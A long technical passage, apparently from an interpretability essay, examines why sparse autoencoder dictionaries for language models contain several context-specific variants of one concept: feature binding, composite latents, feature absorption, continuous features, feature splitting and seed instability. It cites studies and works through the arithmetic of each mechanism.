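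| Active in each sample, K | 20 | 100 |
| Share of samples containing a given vector | 1% | 0.01% |
| K ln(M/K) | about 92 | about 921 |

The last row comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a short list of weighted sums. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) uses a form in which the number of dimensions must be at least a constant times K ln(M/K). The constant is unknown here, so 92 and 921 are useful only for comparison with each other. The number of dimensions a network needs rises only tenfold when the number of vectors rises 500-fold.

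The rise comes from the number of active pairs. If x and y each had a single active feature, matrix binding would need 2 ln(1,000) and outer-product binding ln(1,000,000), which are equal. With ten active features on each side, every feature of x binds to every feature of y, giving 100 active pairs, including some with no particular meaning. If x represents a wet brown duck and y a sleeping capybara, the representation contains "wet" bound to "sleeping" and "duck" bound to "capybara".

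Frady and colleagues also found that the rule somewhat overestimates how well pairs can be recovered, because it assumes that all the vectors are random and independent, and a million pair vectors made from two lists of 1,000 are not. If a weighted sum of feature vectors happens to equal zero, binding every vector in it to the same partner gives another sum that equals zero, so each coincidence among the original features recurs for every partner. In their simulations with entrywise multiplication, the features of a single vector were recoverable above about 40 dimensions, but the bound pairs were recoverable only above about 140.

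Compressed sensing also requires solving for all the strengths together. A sparse autoencoder computes each latent separately with an inner product, so Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's rule of k² log m fits better, and under that rule the number of dimensions needed rises about 45-fold. So even if a network stores the pairs in a way that makes them recoverable in principle, a sparse autoencoder may extract them badly.

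The 100 strengths are also far from independent, because the ten active features on each side determine all of them. For example, if "duck with capybara" and "wet with sleeping" are active, then "duck with sleeping" must be active as well. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't use this structure, so it needs 100 active latents for a sample that a method using the grid could describe with 20 features. The L1 penalty or a limit on active latents then favours merging pairs that often occur together, so a real dictionary might contain blends of pairs instead of a separate latent for each pair.

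### Can a network afford so many pairs?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long objected to the idea that a brain or network represents combinations of features directly, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, argued that this objection assumes a separate unit for every combination. In their example with three colours and three shapes, six units, one for each colour and each shape, leave scenes with two objects ambiguous, as Thorpe's compositional code does. Adding one unit that fires for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle resolves every such ambiguity when the two objects differ in both colour and shape.

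O'Reilly and Busby then trained a network with 200 hidden units to answer questions about where two objects were and how they were related, with 62,400 possible inputs. Many of the hidden units responded to combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to a location regardless of the object, or to an object's features regardless of its location. A catalogue of such a network's representations would include both single features and combinations.

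When features are either present or absent, the strength aᵢbⱼ is 1 exactly when both are present, so it is the logical AND of the two. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how many neurons a single layer needs to make the AND of every pair of m features readable as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Using one neuron for each pair takes about m²/2 neurons. In their construction, each neuron receives a small random subset of the features and responds if at least two of them are active. The average of all neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair approximates the AND of that pair. Other active features disturb this average, but only slightly when few features are active at once. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error tolerance, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log m.

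Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes all the ANDs readable with small errors. So a pair can be readable from a network that never learned to bind anything, which makes readability weaker evidence of a binding mechanism. A sparse autoencoder also might not give these pairs latents, because a pair can be readable along a direction that accounts for very little of the activation. The results apply to very large m and to features that are either on or off, so we can infer little from them about the exact numbers for a network of ordinary size. But they do remove the simplest reason for thinking that m² is impossible.

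### Fixed roles turn the outer product into matrix binding

The million candidates in the example arise because any feature can appear on either side. In a TPR one side usually comes from a short, fixed list of roles, and the count is then much smaller. To see why, write the n² entries of a table as one long column. The projection π becomes an n-by-n² matrix W, and binding filler f to role rⱼ gives

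π(frⱼᵀ) = W(rⱼ ⊗ f) = W(rⱼ ⊗ I)f

The symbol ⊗ here means that we stack n copies of f, multiplying the first copy by the first entry of rⱼ, the second copy by the second entry, and so on. Stacking copies of the identity matrix I in the same way gives a matrix that turns any f into this long column. Both W and rⱼ stay the same from one input to the next, so their product

Aⱼ = W(rⱼ ⊗ I)

is a fixed n-by-n matrix. A structure with L roles becomes A₁f₁ + A₂f₂ + … + A_L f_L, which is matrix binding.

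In the small example, let y = (2, 1, −1) be the vector of a fixed role. Circular convolution with y is the same as multiplying by the matrix with rows (2, −1, 1), (1, 2, −1) and (−1, 1, 2). Multiplying x = (1, 0, 3) by this matrix gives (5, −2, 5), as before. For entrywise multiplication, the matrix has the role's entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The number of vectors is therefore the number of roles times the number of fillers, whether the network uses unrelated matrices or role vectors and a projection. Frady and colleagues get the same product for a sum of several sets of features, each multiplied by its own random label. If a catalogue contains L copies of every concept, the count alone doesn't show which of the two mechanisms made them.

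The number of roles depends on which features vary independently. If a role vector is the sum of ten features that always occur together, those ten act as one role and add one copy of each filler. If a network instead uses 20 grammatical features that combine freely, such as "subject" and "plural", there are 20 × 1,000 role-filler pairs. The number of pairs reaches m² when every feature can serve as a role for every other.

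Smolensky describes a case of this kind in which every letter supplies a role as well as a filler. To represent the string "ab", we can bind a to the role "has b on its right". One practical advantage is that a network can hold "ab" and "cd" at once without confusing them with "ad" and "cb". If the roles were positions, it would store a and c as first letters and b and d as second letters for both pairs of strings. With neighbours as roles, it stores a before b and c before d.

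Neighbours also provide information that positions lack. Smolensky's example is a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that learned to form English past tenses. The regular ending depends on the verb's last sound, as in "weeded", "buzzed" and "bussed", and not on how many sounds precede it. Their network represented each sound by its neighbours on both sides. This requires many units, since 26 letters make 676 pairs with one neighbour and 17,576 triples with two. Rumelhart and McClelland discarded many of the units to keep the network small.

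Adjective-noun pairs are a natural place to look for the m² case in a language model, because there are many possible adjectives and many possible nouns, whereas subject and object are closer to fixed roles. A single network could use both kinds of binding, and some kinds of concept would then have far more vectors than others.

### Pairs that never enter the dictionary

Outer-product binding can also cause the opposite error, in which the catalogue omits something that the network represents. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". If "inspiring" and "architecture" each have a vector, each may occur often enough for a learner to find it. But if the network binds them by an outer product, the activations contain a vector for the combination, which may be too rare for the learner to find. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden representations dark matter.

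In the example with 1,000 features, 10,000 samples contain each feature of x about 100 times, but each pair only once on average, and about 37% of the pairs don't occur at all. Seeing every pair 100 times takes about a million samples. Real features vary much more in how often they occur. If "inspiring" is active in one of every 1,000 samples and "architecture" in one of every 10,000, and they occur independently, the pair occurs once in ten million samples. The 8 billion samples that Bricken and colleagues recorded would then contain the pair about 800 times and "architecture" about 800,000 times.

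Collecting more data solves only part of the problem, because a dictionary also has a limited number of latents. The largest dictionary Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 latents, enough for about 13% of a million pairs. Training reduces the average reconstruction error, and a latent that helps in one sample out of ten million barely reduces it. When latents are scarce, training assigns them to frequent pairs and to pairs with long vectors, so a rare pair gets none even if the data contain hundreds of examples of it.

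A reader may not notice that the catalogue lacks a latent for "inspiring architecture", because latents such as "modern architecture", "religious architecture" and "inspiring speech" make it appear to cover both concepts. The vector for "inspiring architecture" is nearly orthogonal to the vectors of all these latents, so none of them need fire on a text about an inspiring building. The text would then seem unrelated to architecture, and the missing vector would end up in the reconstruction error along with ordinary noise. Matrix binding avoids this problem because it represents the phrase by one vector for "inspiring" in its position and another for "architecture" in its position, and a learner can find each of them from other phrases.

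The network itself may have no trouble with the rare pair. It can multiply two vectors that have never occurred together, and a later layer given one of them can recover the other. O'Reilly and Busby's network had to learn its combinations from examples, but after training on about a quarter of the possible inputs, it still answered about 95% of questions correctly for familiar objects in new locations. A dictionary with a separate latent for each pair can't generalise like this, because it has to be trained on a combination, often many times, before it can represent it. It may therefore have dozens of latents for a common concept but none for its rarer combinations.

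## How sparse training produces similar variants without any binding

Suppose a network never binds features and only adds their vectors. A sparse autoencoder trained on it may still have one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. The network would have one vector each for "preposition", "science" and "poetry", and the autoencoder would have combined "preposition" with "science" in one latent and with "poetry" in the other. A latent whose vector is a sum of several feature vectors that often occur together is called a composite latent. Composite latents produce the same catalogue labels as binding.

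### Why one latent is cheaper than two

Let v and w be orthogonal unit feature vectors that occur together at strength 1, so the activation is x = v + w. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature reconstructs x with two activations of 1, and the L1 penalty is their sum, 2. Decoder vectors must have length one, so a composite latent has the vector (v + w)/√2. It reconstructs x with a single activation of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the composite has a 29% lower penalty and uses one active latent instead of two. For k such features that always occur together, a composite latent reduces the penalty from k to √k.

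Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each decoder vector at one because an autoencoder could otherwise lengthen these vectors and shrink its activations until the penalty almost vanished.

The composite latent makes the code sparser only if the separate latents for v and w stay off when it fires. The encoder can turn them off with negative weights. For example, before ReLU, the latent for v can compute ⟨x, v⟩ − ⟨x, w⟩, the latent for w can compute ⟨x, w⟩ − ⟨x, v⟩, and the composite can compute √2(⟨x, v⟩ + ⟨x, w⟩ − 1). After ReLU, the three activations are 1, 0 and 0 when v occurs alone, and 0, 0 and √2 when v and w occur together.

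Real features vary in strength, but a composite latent adds v and w in a fixed ratio. If v occurs at 1 and w at 0.5, the composite can supply 0.5 of each at an activation of 0.71, and the latent for v can supply the remaining 0.5. The total activation is 1.21, compared with 1.5 for separate latents, so the L1 penalty is still lower with the composite, even though two latents are active either way. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, so it benefits only when the composite replaces two latents with one, which lets another latent represent something else in the text.

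The number of active latents affects how much an autoencoder mixes features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an autoencoder with too few active latents mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and that one with too many also mixes features. The paper's method for choosing the number found the correct value in toy models.

### Common pairs against rare features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that composites can also displace other features. In his example, an autoencoder has three latents for two common features, v and w, and a rare one, u. It may learn v, w and v + w, and leave out u.

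Suppose the L1 penalty has a weight of 0.1. The composite lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.059, each time v and w occur together at strength 1. A latent for u replaces a reconstruction error of 1 with a penalty of 0.1, which lowers the loss by about 0.9 each time u occurs. The composite is therefore the better use of the third latent if v and w occur together more than about 15 times as often as u.

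A fourth latent would let the autoencoder represent u, but Till pointed out that it might instead use the latent for v and w in a different proportion. A commenter on his post said that with unlimited latents and data, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly and with perfect sparsity, yet discard all the structure in the data. Till doubted that the sparsity would be perfect, because a latent for one input would also fire on similar inputs. But neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity objective keeps the autoencoder from learning more latents once it has found the network's own features.

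Till applied this argument to the latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that the network might contain many closely packed features, which a small dictionary groups together and a larger one separates. Till proposed that the network has separate, nearly orthogonal features for "the", for mathematical prose and for physics writing, and that each latent is the sum of the feature for "the" and one of the other two.

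This would explain why the latents point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. If v is "the", w is mathematics and u is physics, the cosine between v + w and v + u is

1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5

which is an angle of 60 degrees. A larger dictionary might add a third feature to get "the" in topology and "the" in abstract algebra. These two latents share both "the" and mathematics, so their cosine is 2/3. The latent for "the" in mathematics has a cosine of 0.82 with each of them and looks like their summary, even though all three are sums of the same few features. And if the composites cover every context in which "the" occurs, the dictionary has no need for a latent for "the" alone.

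A commenter on Till's post compared the decoder vectors of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small with random vectors. The decoder vectors were much closer to both their nearest and their hundredth-nearest neighbours than the random vectors were to theirs. Composites with shared parts would produce this pattern, but so would Bricken and colleagues' closely packed features.

### A toy model with known features

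Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't check its latents against them. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) therefore tested Till's argument on features they had chosen themselves. Their data had two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each input contained one feature from each set. They trained a small network to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network stored each set as a pair of opposite directions, one pair horizontal and the other vertical.

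They then trained autoencoders on the network's activations. When the colour and the shape always had equal strength, only one of five autoencoders found even one original feature. The others found only combinations, which lie on the diagonals between the axes. When the strengths varied independently, nearly all the autoencoders learned the four combinations, regardless of the learning rate or penalty weight.

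A commenter objected that the diagonals are the natural axes of these data. With equal strengths, every activation lies on a diagonal. With independent strengths, the activations fill a square, and the diagonals are its longest lines. Another commenter added that the activations contain no record of which axes the experimenters had in mind. Anders accepted the criticism and agreed that with equal strengths the autoencoder "isn't really learning 'composed features'".

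A third experiment is less open to this objection. Anders and colleagues gave three quarters of the inputs only one feature, so most activations lay on the original axes. More autoencoders then found the original features, but many still did not, and no setting of the learning rate or penalty made them find these features reliably.

The toy model also requires unusually few dictionary entries for composites, because its two colours and two shapes form only four combinations, the same as the number of features. With larger sets, the combinations far outnumber the features. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the original features in such cases, except perhaps where two particular features nearly always occur together.

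### When one feature implies another

In language, one feature often implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so any activation that represents "short" may also represent "starts with S". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied what an autoencoder does with such pairs. They first trained an autoencoder with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Then they changed the data so that a specific feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only with a general feature, present in 25%. The latent for the specific feature learned the sum of both vectors, and the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They call this feature absorption.

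The general feature occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the specific feature in 5%. Separate latents therefore have an average L1 penalty of 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the penalty is 0.20 + 1.41 × 0.05, or about 0.27. (The proof by Chanin and colleagues lets the merged vector have a length greater than one, which lowers the penalty to 0.25, but absorption has the lower penalty either way.) Unlike the composite in Till's example, the merged latent takes up no extra place in the dictionary, because the specific feature never occurs alone and the merged latent can replace the specific feature's latent.

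Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They prompted it to name the first letter of a word, after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the activations at the word. They compared these probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the model, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No autoencoder had first-letter latents that classified words as well as the probes did.

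One latent in layer 3 appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. That latent's vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

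To see whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent's activation to zero. This affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they deleted the S direction from the latent's vector and repeated the experiment, the effect disappeared. So the "short" latent carried the information that the word starts with S.

They counted such cases across the Gemma Scope autoencoders and a smaller number they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, whether it used TopK or an L1 penalty. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, absorption was more frequent when the dictionary had more latents and when fewer were active at once. They concluded that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity is unlikely to remove absorption.

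The counts are probably too low. Chanin and colleagues required the main latents to be completely inactive and one other latent to have a much larger effect than the rest, using thresholds they chose by inspecting examples. Their test also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures absorption without switching latents off. It counts full absorption when the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. It also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

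Absorption can also be partial. In another toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. When both were present, the merged latent activated at 1.05 and the general feature's own latent at 0.67, so the merged vector must be about 0.31 times the general feature plus 0.95 times the specific one. Two such latents that absorb the same general feature would have a cosine of only about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for full absorption. If two word latents each had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, as the "short" latent does, the shared letter would add just 0.014 to the cosine between them. So variants that come from adding features can be nearly orthogonal, as echo features are.

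Looking at which latents fire together doesn't solve this problem. A common way to match a general latent with its specific version is to check whether the general one fires whenever the specific one does. Under full absorption, the general latent doesn't fire in those cases, so the check misses the pair. The check also produces false matches. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired.

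### Breaking latents into more basic ones

If a latent's vector is a sum of feature vectors, a second round of dictionary learning might recover the parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents, which had been trained on GPT-2 small. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them for each decoder vector.

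The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test the decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%.

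The test is slightly circular, because each meta-latent's description was based on the descriptions of all the latents that use it, including the one to be identified. But the average meta-latent contributes to about 85 latents, so the circularity probably accounts for little of the result.

A comparison with smaller dictionaries gives more direct support for composites. Leask and colleagues found that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size trained on the network's activations. When they replaced each meta-latent's vector with the most similar vector from such an autoencoder and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary therefore look like sums of latents in a smaller one.

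The meta-autoencoder explained about 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. If every latent were an exact sum of a few shared features, a good meta-autoencoder with enough meta-latents would explain nearly all of it. Some of the remaining 45% may be unexplained because the meta-autoencoder had only 2,304 meta-latents, and some may be specific to concepts such as Einstein. The decomposition also doesn't prove that the large autoencoder merged the features. If the network itself had an Einstein feature whose vector pointed partly towards "scientist" and "famous", the meta-autoencoder would decompose that vector in much the same way.

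This method also can't find echo features. The vectors v and Av are nearly orthogonal and have no part in common, so training a meta-autoencoder on them doesn't favor a shared meta-latent. Its results can support the claim that a dictionary contains composites, but we can't use them to count the copies that binding makes.

### One continuous feature, several latents

An autoencoder can also produce several similar latents without merging or binding if the feature is not a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied features that need two or more dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the space splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The days of the week, arranged on a circle, are irreducible by this definition, while latitude and longitude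 could be split into two independent features.

If the autoencoder used two latents to span the plane of the circle, both would have to be active for most days. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so Engels and colleagues argued that the autoencoder will instead learn many latents pointing in different directions within the plane. The arithmetic is the same as for composites. For a point halfway between two perpendicular directions, the penalty is 1.41 times the point's distance from the centre if the autoencoder uses both directions, but equals that distance if the point has its own latent.

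Seven latents spaced evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.62. Twelve are 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87. If the activations also contain a component for "this is a day of the week" and each latent includes it, all the cosines rise.

Engels and colleagues used this prediction to search for such features. They grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and inspected the shapes that appeared. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also gave evidence that these models use them to calculate with days and months.

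Monday and Tuesday are different concepts, so separate latents for them are not duplicates. A dictionary might also cover the years of the twentieth century with ten latents, each responding to a range of years. These latents cover different parts of one feature, but a reader could easily label several of them "a year in the twentieth century" and conclude that the network stores that concept several times.

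Autoencoders may not always divide up continuous features in this way. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models how an autoencoder distributes its latents among features that form curves or surfaces, known as manifolds. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to i^−(1+α), and the error on one manifold falls in proportion to n^−β as it receives n latents. If β is smaller than α, the error on common manifolds falls so slowly that they can keep receiving more latents while rarer features get none. But autoencoders trained on toy manifolds whose points also varied in their distance from the centre did not tile them, and extra latents soon stopped helping. Neither α nor β is known for real networks, so it is unclear how much this effect occurs in language models.

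### Telling the sources apart

The predictions below are derived rather than measured, and they assume idealised feature vectors that have length one and are nearly orthogonal. The vector v represents a concept, and each variant combines it with a different context. For outer-product binding, c and d are the context vectors, and the projection π approximately preserves inner products.

| Source of the variants | Two variants | Cosine between them | Change from one context to the other |
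|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix binding | A₁v and A₂v | near 0 | one linear map for every concept |
| Outer-product binding | π(vcᵀ) and π(vdᵀ) | the cosine between c and d | one linear map for every concept |
| Composite latents | v + w and v + u | 0.5 | the same offset, u − w, for every concept |
| Continuous feature | neighbouring points on a curve | close to 1 if they are close together | a step along the curve |

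With outer-product binding, the inner product of two bound variants is ⟨vcᵀ, vdᵀ⟩ = ⟨v, v⟩⟨c, d⟩, so their cosine equals the cosine between the contexts c and d. This cosine is near zero if the contexts are unrelated. But otherwise unrelated contexts may share a component. For example, science and poetry might both activate a feature for written prose. If this component makes up half the squared length of each context vector, the cosine is 0.5.

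The same can happen with matrix binding if A₁ and A₂ contain a common matrix. Since absorbed features can also have a cosine near zero, we can't tell from the cosine alone whether two variants come from binding or from composites.

A sharper test uses two concepts in the same two contexts. Take latents for prepositions in science, prepositions in poetry, "the" in science and "the" in poetry. If they are composites, then before the autoencoder scales the vectors to length one,

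(v_prep + v_poetry) − (v_prep + v_science) = (v_the + v_poetry) − (v_the + v_science)

Both sides equal v_poetry − v_science, so the concept cancels out. The four vectors form a parallelogram, and the two differences have a cosine of 1.

With binding, subtracting one variant of a concept from another doesn't cancel out the concept. If A₁ marks science and A₂ marks poetry, the differences are (A₂ − A₁)v_prep and (A₂ − A₁)v_the. For random orthogonal matrices, the cosine between these differences is about the same as the cosine between v_prep and v_the, which is near zero for unrelated concepts. Outer-product binding gives the same result, because each fixed context acts as a matrix. A component common to both contexts raises the cosine between the variants, but it drops out when we subtract, so it doesn't produce a constant offset.

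The two concepts should therefore be as unrelated as possible. Prepositions and "the", for example, might share a component for "function word", and binding would then give their differences a common part as well.

Scaling the decoder vectors to length one can also distort the parallelogram. If the science feature is stronger than the poetry feature, this scaling shortens the two composites by different amounts, so subtracting one from the other leaves part of the concept behind. Multiplying each decoder vector by its latent's typical activation should roughly restore the original length.

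A linear map can fit well even without binding, because it can reproduce the effect of an offset. The matrix I + (u − w)wᵀ turns v + w into v + u for every v orthogonal to w. Evidence for binding would be a single linear map that fits well where a constant offset fits badly, and that also predicts variants of concepts the researcher didn't use to find it. The second requirement is needed because, in n dimensions, some linear map fits any n or fewer linearly independent pairs perfectly, even if the pairs are unrelated.

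## Context-specific variants in published feature catalogues

The parallelogram test requires latents for two concepts that both occur in the same two contexts. Published catalogues contain many latents that look suitable. The best-known come from the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer transformer. These dictionaries all describe the same network, so we can follow a concept from a small dictionary to a large one.

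### Prepositions, "the" and base64

In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, latent 3533 is for prepositions in scientific text and latent 3977 is for those in discussions of poetry. Wattenberg and Viégas note that the catalogue has no latent for English prepositions in general. Composites that cover every context would explain this gap, but so would outer-product binding, which may leave no general vector to find.

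The word "the" has far more variants. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, has one for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. It also fires on adjectives such as "special" before a noun, so "a mathematical noun is coming" describes it about as well as "the" does. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has narrower versions. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian". In one of the larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the".

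Their third example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token in these strings. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, three latents together cover the same strings, and the dictionary with 16,384 has many more base64 latents.

One of the three latents fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent is useful because the model's tokenizer merges two consecutive digits into one token. A single-digit token is therefore never followed by another digit, and this latent promotes digits much less than the letter latent does. Bricken and colleagues found that the third latent fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, after noticing that it responds strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces.

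Each of these three latents reflects a distinction that the other two do not, so they are not copies of one concept. Merging them under the label "base64" would hide that the network separates encoded text from other encoded data. Counting latents that share a word in their labels can therefore overstate multiplicity.

### Variants in larger models

The pattern also appears in models with more than one layer. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, hosts a dictionary of 49,152 latents for the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. One latent is labelled "the definite article 'the'" and promotes "midst", "meantime", "vicinity" and "aftermath". A second latent from this dictionary is labelled "instances of the word 'the' in various contexts" and promotes "end", "expiration", "onset" and "arrival". A third latent on Neuronpedia has almost the same label as the second but promotes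 "brunt", "plunge", "reins" and "blame".

A language model wrote these labels, and they don't distinguish the three latents. The promoted words suggest that the latents differ by the word before "the" rather than by topic, as in "in the midst", "until the end" and "take the plunge". The latents fire on 0.078%, 0.056% and 0.029% of tokens. Roughly one word in twenty of English text is "the", so even if the three never overlap, they cover only about one occurrence in thirty. The dictionary probably has many other latents for the rest.

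If the context really is the preceding word, binding and sparse training may both have contributed to these latents. An attention head that attends to the previous token would add Av_take to the residual stream at "the", so the stream would contain v_the + Av_take. An autoencoder could then use one active latent instead of two by learning this sum as a single vector. That latent would be a composite with an echo feature as one of its parts.

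Anthropic later trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives their sizes as 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In the largest, the neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge latent include latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. A smaller dictionary has a broader San Francisco latent in the same region of vector space. The latents for these places represent related but different concepts with similar vectors. That similarity needs an explanation whether or not any concept has several copies.

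### Feature splitting and its two readings

Bricken and colleagues use "feature splitting" to describe how one broad latent in a small dictionary gives way to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. To trace this, they calculated the cosine similarity between two latents' activations twice, first on the tokens where one latent fires and then on the tokens where the other fires. They linked the latents if the higher similarity exceeded about 0.4. Starting from three latents for technical writing in the smallest dictionary, they found that latents can both split and merge from one dictionary to the next, so the links do not form a tree. The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", and slightly different noun phrases follow each word.

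On one reading, the network itself uses the narrow features, and a small dictionary combines them because it has too few latents to represent each one separately. Bricken and colleagues favour this reading, at least in part, and explain the small angles between related latents by their similar effects on the output. For example, any feature that fires on a full stop should predict a space and a capital letter, whatever the text is about, so several such features would need similar activations.

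They also argue that a network might benefit from a separate feature for "the" in physics. In a one-layer transformer, the middle layer adds its output almost directly to the scores of possible next tokens. Suppose "the" and "physics" have independent vectors, and the best scores for "Lagrangian" would be 0 after "the" in other texts, 2 after other words in physics, and 5 after "the" in physics. The independent vectors can only add 0 and 2, for a total of 2. A third vector that is active only for "the" in physics can add the remaining 3.

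This argument is weaker for deeper networks. In the middle of GPT-2, the stream can hold "the" and "physics" separately, and a later layer can compute the combination. It is also unclear how often a plain sum is inadequate. Adding scores multiplies probabilities, so the sum already gives a large boost to a word that is likely both after "the" and in physics.

On the other reading, the narrow latents are combinations of simpler features that the autoencoder has merged, as in Till's account. Bricken and colleagues also considered this possibility, noting that a code with one unit per combination is sparser than a compositional code. Their L1 penalty may therefore have pushed the dictionary too far towards combinations, and a better method might recover separate features for "the" and "physics" from the same network.

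One of their control experiments helps to rule out a third possibility, that the variants merely reflect regularities in the text. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer and trained a dictionary on the shuffled network. The dictionary contained many latents for single tokens, and others they could not interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. So the variants depend on something the network learned. But the experiment doesn't show whether the network represents "the" and "physics" separately, because a trained network that did so would also differ from a shuffled one.

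Catalogue entries can show that a dictionary contains context-specific variants, but they can't identify the mechanism, because a latent with the vector v + w and a latent with the vector π(vwᵀ) may fire on the same texts and promote the same tokens. Even if the first reading is correct, the network may have learned a separate unit for each useful combination, as in Thorpe's local code, rather than using a binding mechanism.

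### Different seeds, different variants

If the narrow latents reflect features of the network itself, a dictionary retrained from a different random starting point (seed) should find them again. Bricken and colleagues matched latents across their two transformers and found a median correlation of 0.72 between the activations of a latent and its closest match, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' neurons. They suggested that the poor matches might have arisen because the dictionaries had split the same features differently or because the transformers had learned different features.

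Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, removed the second possibility by keeping the network fixed. They trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They then matched latents one-to-one across the dictionaries to maximize average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors gave the same match, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

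Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One fired on definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, and a language model given this description could predict well where it fired. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.27 with it and seemed to respond to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example to show that such cases exist, so it isn't typical, but it is a context-specific variant that one seed produced and another did not.

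Other measurements give higher figures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, though most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Their criterion was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, because only the decoder vectors had to match, and their dictionaries were half the size. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and is higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

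The cutoff of 0.7 also affects these numbers. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a dictionary entry for sentence-ending punctuation, learned with three different seeds on Pythia-160M. The entry from one seed had cosines of 0.65 and 0.79 with its counterparts from the other two. The usual cutoff would reject the first match, even though the texts that most activated the entry showed the same pattern with all three seeds.

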